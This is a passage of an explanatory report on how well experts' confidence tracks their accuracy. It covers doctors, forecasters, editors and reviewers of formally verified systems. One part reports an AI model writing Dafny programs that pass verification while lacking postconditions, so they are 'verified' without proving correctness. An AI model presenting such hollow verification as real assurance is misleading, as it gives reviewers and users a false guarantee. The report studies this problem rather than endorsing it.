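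For diagnoses in general, their conclusion is too strong. The percentages imply that 35 of 58 diagnoses were fully correct at the highest level of certainty, 12 of 30 at the middle level and 13 of 38 at the lowest. A chi-squared test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce differences at least this large, gives p ≈ 0.03. The abstract calls the differences nonsignificant, perhaps because the researchers tested all three outcomes together, which gives p ≈ 0.11. Diagnoses made with more certainty were probably somewhat more likely to be fully correct, but about four in ten of those made with complete certainty still missed something relevant.

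These rates do not apply to all confident diagnoses, because autopsied patients are not typical. Doctors performed autopsies on fewer than half of the 270 patients who died in the unit. They more often chose younger patients, and patients without chronic disease whose diagnosis was very uncertain; 15 of the 16 patients in that last group had an autopsy. When doctors were sure of a diagnosis but still arranged an autopsy, something about the case may have bothered them.

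The study also included only patients who had died, which can exaggerate the error rate even if every death leads to an autopsy. Suppose doctors make 1,000 confident diagnoses and 100 are wrong. If 10% of the correctly diagnosed patients die and 40% of the misdiagnosed ones do, there will be 90 deaths in the first group and 40 in the second. Autopsies would reveal errors in 40 of 130 cases, or 31%, although the true error rate is 10%.

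Hospitals can reduce the first problem by performing autopsies on nearly everyone who dies. One intensive care unit did so for 93% of the 140 patients who died there, and researchers who studied 100 of the files found that 16% had a missed diagnosis that would probably have changed the treatment. In another study, doctors said whether they would have requested each autopsy. The autopsy failed to confirm the main diagnosis in 15% of the cases where they would have requested one and 14% of those where they would not, so their sense of which cases needed checking apparently didn't help find the errors.

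Incident reports about software have the same problem. Investigators look closely at systems that have failed but not at confident approvals that caused no trouble, even if the specification was invalid.

### Doctors checking AI advice

AI advice can reduce a doctor's accuracy, calibration or both. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and is 80% confident, and misleading advice reduces their accuracy to 45%. If their confidence also falls to 45%, they are still well calibrated, and colleagues will know to check the result. If their confidence stays at 80%, they have lost calibration as well. Most experiments on wrong advice have focused on accuracy.

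In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group:

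| Average experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Those with more experience did better only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced were wrong more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from 82.3% with correct suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones, but bad advice may not account for the whole drop, because the published results don't include unaided scores for the same images. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real products.

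The least experienced radiologists were also less confident in their ratings than the other two groups, which was appropriate given their results. However, a test of calibration would need to check whether anyone's confidence fell on the 12 images with wrong suggestions, which the groups' average confidence does not show.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison with unaided work. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition, too few to establish that very experienced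 readers are immune, but both studies suggest that experience protects accuracy against bad advice.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make a mistake harder to spot than a wrong number on a scale. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomized trial of whether a language model improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors with access to better answers than their own often failed to benefit from them, so they also misjudged when to trust themselves.

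*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 single-blind randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether flawed AI advice would mislead doctors trained in AI. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave them six invented cases, let them consult ChatGPT if they wished, and randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious deliberate errors. The doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its advice was probably larger than the difference between the groups.

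All the doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, but some were still misled by plausible mistakes. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The main outcome was a reasoning score, which does not measure whether the misled doctors had any doubts.

People who know less have more to gain from advice and are less able to reject it when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Friedman (1999) similarly found that the diagnostic software of the 1990s helped students more than residents and faculty.

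Two studies provide more direct evidence about confidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined what radiology residents changed after seeing AI output. They changed ratings for various reasons, sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. This can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. For example, if the AI agrees with a resident's mistaken diagnosis, the resident keeps the diagnosis but becomes surer of it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, AI support slightly raised confidence. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate and the most confident, so their greater confidence was at least partly justified.

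Doctors may rely on AI less in real clinics than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which some consultations used a chatbot's assessment. The researchers could not distinguish doctors' notes from those consultations from notes written without the chatbot, which they took as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting its conclusions. But they were looking for a general change in the notes, so they could easily have missed occasional cases of a doctor accepting a serious error.

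### What carries over to reviewers of specifications

The hard–easy effect probably applies to specifications too. A reviewer who is well calibrated on short, familiar formulas may be badly overconfident about a long one whose clauses interact, because a hard specification does not always look hard. The fault in the robot's specification, for example, was a single number, 20 instead of 30. So a reviewer's record on routine work is a poor guide to how far to trust them on unusual work.

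Doctors were often somewhat more confident when they were right, but they were nearly as confident when they missed an emergency as when they correctly dismissed a headache. The intensive care study had too few fatal errors to show whether certainty predicted them. An organization would have the same difficulty checking a reviewer's confidence against the few invalid specifications that matter most.

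In medicine, as in code review, feedback often arrives late or not at all. A patient may take an unsolved problem to another hospital, and Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians who hear nothing may act as if they had been right. Nederhand and colleagues found that prompt feedback can help. People who learned the correct diagnosis after each of three cases had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on the next three (0.18 compared with 0.26). The result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Students and specialists seemed to benefit alike.

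Doctors still have two advantages over people who review specifications, the first of which is repetition. The doctors in the headache experiment saw an average of 24 such patients a month, or nearly 290 a year, and many of those patients had similar conditions. If a reviewer judges 20 specifications a year and misses one of the two that are invalid, ten years of work would provide only ten missed faults to learn from, probably in very different systems.

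Doctors' other advantage is that a patient's illness usually develops in a way that tests the diagnosis. An invalid specification may never be tested, because the robot may never encounter the situation in which the bad plan is possible, or may happen to choose a good plan every time. The reviewer would then see years without an accident as confirmation. Even specialists who had seen patients for years had only modest insight into their own errors, so there is little reason to expect more from reviewers who learn of theirs so rarely. Weather forecasters are in a much better position because they find out the next day whether it rained.

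## Scored predictions by forecasters and other experts

Weather forecasters are generally well calibrated when they predict rain. In 1965 the US weather service began adding probabilities to its public rain forecasts nationwide, so its forecasters regularly gave a numerical probability and soon found out whether it had rained. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed results from April 1967 to March 1968. Across more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probability differed from how often it rained by an average of three percentage points. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities, both in routine work and in experiments.

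### Forecasts of rain

Expertise in meteorology alone did not produce this result. In an earlier experiment by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters in Montana and Seattle made 7,188 judgments about the chance of rain the next day and generally set it too high. In another, two forecasters made 241 judgments about the probability that the next day's high temperature would fall within a certain range, and they were consistently overconfident. Murphy thought the routine rain forecasts were better because forecasters had become used to working with probabilities, and because these were real forecasts made on the job.

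Forecasters may be sensible to overstate the chance of rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. Reviewers of specifications, by contrast, are often biased towards approval, although a wrong approval can do far more damage than a wrong rejection.

Measuring calibration also requires agreement on what counts as being right. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, had not settled whether "precipitation" included a trace of less than a hundredth of an inch. Their six-hour forecasts put the probability too high if traces were excluded, and their twelve-hour forecasts put it too low if traces were included. Calibration was very good for six-hour forecasts with traces included and for twelve-hour forecasts with traces excluded. There may be no agreed standard for scoring reviewers of specifications,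 as with the mathematicians who judged proofs.

Forecasters can convey useful confidence without stating probabilities. In 1906 the government astronomer for Western Australia, Ernest Cooke, reported on 1,951 forecasts that he had graded by how sure he was. The forecasts he graded "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for "normal probability" and 78.7% for "doubtful". His grades had clear resolution, and anyone who had seen his record could convert them into percentages. No comparable record exists for formal-methods experts who report being "very confident".

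### Political experts and trained forecasters

Results from political forecasting are much less encouraging. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Over about two decades, they gave probabilities for many possible events, and he scored their answers against what happened. Experts were no more accurate on questions in their own specialty than experts from other fields were. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat both groups.

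Experts' calibration depended more on how they thought than on their credentials. Those who drew on many ideas and often qualified their views were better calibrated than those who explained events through one big theory. The second group did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend the theory.

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several estimates, update when news arrived and review past forecasts for errors. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of this training improved Brier scores by 6% to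 11% over four years of tournaments. An improvement of that size would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about the effect of training than any comparison of formal-methods experts with novices. It is less direct evidence about calibration, because forecasters can also improve their Brier scores by being right more often or by separating likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. But the training did reduce overconfidence, which was already small. Forecasters' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by about three percentage points over three years of the tournament. The course mostly taught general methods of estimation, so people can learn to state sensible probabilities without first becoming experts on the subject they are forecasting.

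On questions about AI, however, subject experts have recently done better than skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. When it assessed the early results in 2025, it found that the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to the outcomes of four questions about AI progress, and the superforecasters about 10%. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

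Both groups were badly surprised, though the experts somewhat less so. This is weak evidence about either group's calibration, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have been wrong on all four questions. It does suggest that a good record on political questions does not guarantee good probabilities in a fast-changing field.

### Whether people who know more know how much they know

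Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made this question the title of a 1977 paper, *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* In their experiments, as described in the 1976 review, people chose between two answers and then stated the probability that they had chosen correctly, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty).

A little knowledge improved calibration. When people had to say whether European or Asian children had drawn some pictures, or whether a stock would rise or fall, they were right about half the time and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. When the task was to tell European handwriting from American, people who first studied ten labelled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than people who studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

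Calibration depended largely on how hard the questions were. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, average accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence only from 65% to 86%. Confidence rose and fell with accuracy (r = 0.91) but varied less than half as much. The same hard–easy effect made doctors very overconfident on difficult cases. It can also make less knowledgeable people look more cautious relative to their accuracy. Among psychology graduate students, the weakest were 82% confident and 85% right on easy questions, while the strongest were 71% confident and 69% right on hard ones.

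Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then tested whether expertise improves calibration apart from making the questions easier. They thought that experts might better know the limits of their knowledge because they had thought more about the whole subject. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated on psychology.

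This is a fairer test than most comparisons of experts with novices, because the same people took both halves and found them equally hard. But graduate students are only moderately expert, and answering a factual question is much simpler than validating a specification.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared real specialists with other people in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall, which the Templeton Foundation's account of the study attributes to their getting more answers right. They were more confident than nonexperts in their correct answers, but also at least as confident in their wrong ones. Their confidence was little better than nonexperts' at separating questions they would probably get right from those they would probably get wrong, which is the ability measured by the last term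 in the earlier formula for the Brier score.

This means that experts can be better calibrated on average while their mistakes are just as hard for a manager to find. The result also differs from capture the flag, where the people familiar with formal methods seemed more overconfident than the others. This may be because their training made them only slightly more accurate on that task, not enough to justify their extra confidence.

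### What experts on overconfidence do

Experts might correct these errors if they knew about them. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested eight people, themselves included, who had all read the research on overconfidence. They compared these experts with 12 untrained people and 15 who had earlier practiced stating probabilities and received feedback on their calibration. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

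| | Untrained | Trained with feedback | Probability experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Confidence minus accuracy (percentage points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Average squared miss in calibration | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Change in confidence per point of change in accuracy | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, but they overcorrected, and all eight were underconfident. As a group, they were not detectably better calibrated than the untrained people, but they were better at noticing when questions were hard. For every ten points that accuracy fell between the easy and hard questions (last row), the experts' confidence fell by six points and the untrained group's by about four.

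The people trained with feedback had the best calibration score but were no more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may have been lucky, because the test was about as hard as the ones they had practiced on.

### Better estimates in narrower ranges

The evidence so far has mostly concerned confidence in a single answer. Experts can also express uncertainty as a range, such as being 90% sure that a project will take between four and seven months. If they are well calibrated, 90% of these ranges will contain the true value. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested whether expertise improves such ranges.

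The participants were 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 quantities about the university and 20 about the technology industry. Each group served as experts on one subject and novices on the other, so a general difference between students and professionals, such as age or caution, could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

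Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of students who came from San Diego. On these, McKenzie and colleagues compared three things:

1. The middle of the range. Experts' ranges were centered closer to the true value, which made them more likely to contain it.
2. The width of the range. Experts' ranges were also narrower, which made them less likely to contain it.
3. The share of ranges that contained the true value. The two effects nearly cancelled out, giving 44% for experts and 41% for novices, a difference that was not significant.

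Suppose, for example, that a novice's best guesses miss by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and an expert's by amounts with a standard deviation of 10. Each then gives a range around the best guess:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 20 | 10 |
| Range given | ±10 | ±5 |
| Ranges that contain the true value | 38% | 38% |
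| Range needed to be right 90% of the time | ±33 | ±16 |

The expert's estimates are twice as accurate as the novice's, but the expert's ranges are half as wide, so they contain the true value no more often. With the novice's range of ±10, the expert would have been right 68% of the time.

Training can also make reviewers more accurate in their yes-or-no verdicts without making them less overconfident. A novice who is right 60% of the time and 75% confident is overconfident by 15 points. If training raises accuracy to 75% and confidence to 90%, the gap is still 15 points.

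Expertise helped somewhat on the questions that asked for quantities instead of percentages. Experts' ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 36% for novices' ranges, because experts were again closer to the truth but this time did not give narrower ranges. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this result was unusual, because half of the industry figures ran to millions or billions and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough.

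These experts knew their subjects but did not normally estimate such figures in their work, so they are a reasonable comparison for formal-methods researchers, who know temporal logic but seldom validate specifications by eye. Professionals who make estimates as part of their job may do better. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which auditors gave 98% ranges for account balances, and the true balance fell inside the range 93% of the time. But the researchers had trained the auditors in stating probabilities and did not test novices, so the auditors' skill at auditing may not explain the result.

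People who consult experts seem to expect better calibration than they get. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students guessed that experts' ranges would contain the true value 75% of the time and novices' 48%. They were nearly right about the novices but far too optimistic about the experts. They correctly expected experts' ranges to be narrower and closer to the truth. People can see immediately how narrow a range is, but judging calibration requires checking many ranges against the truth.

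### Editors judging research ideas

People who judge research ideas get even less feedback than people who estimate percentages. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to read short summaries of management research ideas, sort each idea into one of four levels of quality, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A separate group of 174 junior researchers did the same. Gong and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the work.

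The editors were right 36.2% of the time on average and the juniors 31.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Confidence barely tracked correctness in either group:

| | Editors | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average confidence when right | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| p-value | 0.273 | 0.0000017 |

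Only the juniors' correlation was significant but, as in capture the flag, that does not show that the groups differ. The juniors gave 2,530 ratings and the editors 384, and a larger sample can make a smaller correlation significant. The editors' correlation of 0.056 would also have been significant with as many ratings as the juniors gave (p ≈ 0.005), and the juniors' correlation would not have been significant with only 384 (p ≈ 0.06).

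The difference between the two correlations is not statistically reliable (z ≈ 0.7, p ≈ 0.5). The test treats every rating as independent, but each editor gave eight and each junior about 15, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Both correlations are also too small to be of practical use, because even the juniors' confidence accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether they were right.

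The scoring is open to question as well, because an editor who disagreed with a journal's decision may have been right. Gong and colleagues also removed the methods and results, which editors would normally read, from the summaries.

Still, the summaries contained information that the editors were not using. Gong and colleagues trained small language models on 4,479 other summaries, each labelled with the standing of its journal. The best model correctly predicted the journal's standing for 59.2% of the ideas, and the trained models were more confident when they were right. An editor rarely finds out what became of a rejected idea, let alone gets thousands of scored judgments to learn from.

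### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposite views of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuitive judgment. The situation must contain regular patterns that link what the expert can see to what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They did not think an expert's confidence could replace these conditions, because people often feel sure when the information in front of them fits together, even if it is poor or incomplete.

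Weather forecasters meet both conditions. So do expert bridge players and oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Political experts making long-range forecasts meet neither condition well. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that such feedback is rare in ordinary life, where experience can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

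The content of the feedback also affects how calibration improves. In a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, students read personality profiles and judged whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. Oskamp taught one group some diagnostic rules and told them which answers were right. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while their confidence stayed at 78%. He showed another group how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups became better calibrated because the gap between their confidence and accuracy narrowed.

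The programmers who saw their results on three coding tasks may likewise have learned what faults to look for but not how much to trust their own confidence.

Validating specifications only partly meets the condition of regular patterns. A formula has an exact meaning, and experts can learn to look for some recurring faults, such as a time limit that ends too early or an "until" that requires more than the writer intended. What people want is less regular because it varies between systems, and a gap that is harmless for one robot can be disastrous for another.

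Prompt feedback is the condition that validation is furthest from meeting. Formal-methods experts have tools that quickly expose mistakes in verification but cannot show whether the specification was the right one. Kahneman and Klein observed that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. Experts may therefore have gained well-founded confidence in writing formulas and proofs, then carried it over to validation, where it has not been tested. That would fit the capture-the-flag result, although nobody has tested this explanation.

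Even with better feedback, poor calibration would take a long time to detect. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says "20%" when the right figure is 35%, and "80%" when it is 70%. After 100 scored judgments, this person could still have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. A reviewer who validates 20 specifications a year would need five years to reach 100 judgments, even with the right answer supplied every time.

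## What the record of verified systems shows about expert confidence

Researchers and users have found faults in some verified systems over years of use. These faults show which parts of a verified system experts were wrong to rely on. They are much weaker evidence about calibration, because nobody seems to have recorded how sure the experts were before anyone found the faults.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to human judgment

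A machine-checked proof guarantees that a program meets its specification only if everything the proof depends on is right. That includes the specification, the assumptions about the program's environment, the unverified code around the program and the tools that checked the proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which is hard to do correctly because servers crash and networks lose messages. Most of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.

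| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that the program had passed |

The proofs covered the protocols, the rules that the servers follow to keep their copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched for protocol bugs, but found none in the three verified systems. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing these counts, because the unverified systems had far more features and users, and their bugs came from public reports. Still, protocols are hard to implement, so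 finding no bugs in them is good evidence that the proofs worked.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute this success to redundancy. A verified component can violate a verified property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the tools have a matching fault that hides it. Suppose 10% of components have a serious bug and the specification would miss 10% of such bugs. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, only 1% of components will have a serious bug that the specification misses. But they may not be independent, since a developer who misunderstands what users need can make the same mistake in both the code and the specification.

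Even verified code can fail in ways that the proof does not cover. When a Verdi server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, another server ran out of memory in a function generated from verified code. The proof did not limit how much memory the function could use.

Commercial verification tools can also be wrong. Donaldson describes testing several products that check whether a hardware design matches a C program. Companies trust these products enough to use them for sign-off. The tests exposed faults in major products, including some faults that undermined the products' guarantees. The vendors have since fixed them.

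### A fault that the developers did not consider a fault

IronFleet's specification shows why it can be hard to score an expert even after someone reports a problem. Suppose a computer asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and resends the request. If the server carries out both requests, the counter goes up by 2. IronFleet's code prevented this, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues removed this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

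The developers replied that they had known about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, did not include protection against repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

If the developers were confident that their specification expressed what they meant by linearizability, they were right. Customers who took the word to include protection against repeats would have been wrong to rely on the proof for that, and Fonseca and colleagues themselves missed the gap at first. An expert's confidence can therefore be justified for the question the expert has in mind but mislead someone who has a different question.

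### Compilers and cryptographic libraries

CompCert, the verified C compiler, is the best-known success. Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 of those bugs were in CompCert, about a third of the average per compiler. More impressively, CompCert's bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover, and its verified stages withstood testing that exposed many errors in the corresponding stages of ordinary compilers.

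HACL*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has a similar record. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), one of the library's developers, reports on nine years of its use. The library has 245,000 lines of verified source code. The team twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that support the generated code.

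Kobeissi (2026), a critic of the newer library libcrux, found a higher proportion of faults in material that was supposed to be verified. The paper, *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Four were in the specifications and proofs. The other nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

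One of those four was a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. A proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had "admitted" this proof, meaning they had set the tool to accept it without checking. The project's status file still listed the module as verified, according to the *Cryspen Series* (2026) from Kobeissi's own company, Symbolic Software.

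On the day this criticism appeared, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. That could be literally true, because the wrong constant was in the specification, not in the code that runs. Bhargavan also stressed that a proof does not make a library free of bugs and that not all of libcrux was verified. But a customer who read only the status file had no reason to doubt this module. The developers could have had well-placed private doubts that their public record did not show.

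### Specifications that require almost nothing

A program can also pass verification because its specification is so weak that nearly any program would satisfy it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The program verifier Dafny proves that the result satisfies a condition called "MaxCorrect", but the specification defines MaxCorrect only as the result being zero or more. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A reviewer who sees that Dafny has proved "MaxCorrect" but doesn't read its definition could easily approve the program.

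Vempaty and colleagues tested how much a passing result meant in practice by having the language model Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using a published method. The model made ten attempts at each problem in a standard set of 164 simple problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had not proved that they returned the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a condition from the separate specification.

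The programs may still have been correct, and 92.6% of all the attempts passed the problem set's basic tests. Dafny had also proved more limited properties, such as that the programs would finish running. The example in the method's prompt contained no postcondition, which may be why the model seldom wrote one. A postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate specification. But someone who heard only that 99.1% of the programs were "verified" would probably assume a much stronger guarantee.

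The researchers' own system requires every program to have a postcondition linked to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications could explain many of these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the language the programs ran in.

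Other specification gaps are easier to miss. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy it. Across 762 tasks, only 42.3% of the AI-written programs that passed verification also passed all three of the paper's checks on their specifications.

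The reference specifications, which served as the answer key, had problems too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 for review and judged 36 to be probably defective. That is nearly 5% of the whole set, and the other 701 did not get the same review. Scoring experts against an answer key like this will mark some correct judgments as wrong.

### Whether a formal theorem is the intended one

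Mathematicians face the same problem when an AI system produces a proof in Lean, because the proof checker itself is occasionally wrong. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof, caused it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. An old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers produced a fix an hour after they received the bug report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

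De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its consistency. Checking a proof with all of them makes it much less likely that a kernel bug will let an invalid proof through. But none of the kernels can check whether the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In ordinary notation, it claims that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then:

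aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. According to the post, any mathematician competent in Lean should see the mistake.

This mistake is relatively safe because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous. If someone restricted the statement to positive numbers but accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of that weaker theorem. Fermat proved that case in the 17th century, more than 300 years before the general theorem was proved.

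Some formal proofs cover less than readers might assume, even when nobody has made a mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily conclude that Lean had checked the whole result.

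Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

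That is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have made such a precise theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A formal statement without a proof lacks this evidence. For example, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. Nobody had proved it at the time of the post, so confidence in the statement had to come from people reading the definitions.

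A correct formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its formal proof in Lean and found that the two did not correspond. The theorem can still be true and proved, but mathematicians who want to rely on the written argument have to check it separately.

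### What experts report in surveys

Surveys are the most direct record of what formal-methods experts believe about their work. In 2020, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 prominent experts to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. One question asked whether it was possible to design trustworthy systems without formal methods:

| Answer | Share of experts |
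|---|---|
| Definitely | 16.2% |
| Probably | 21.5% |
| Probably not | 33.1% |
| Definitely not | 29.2% |

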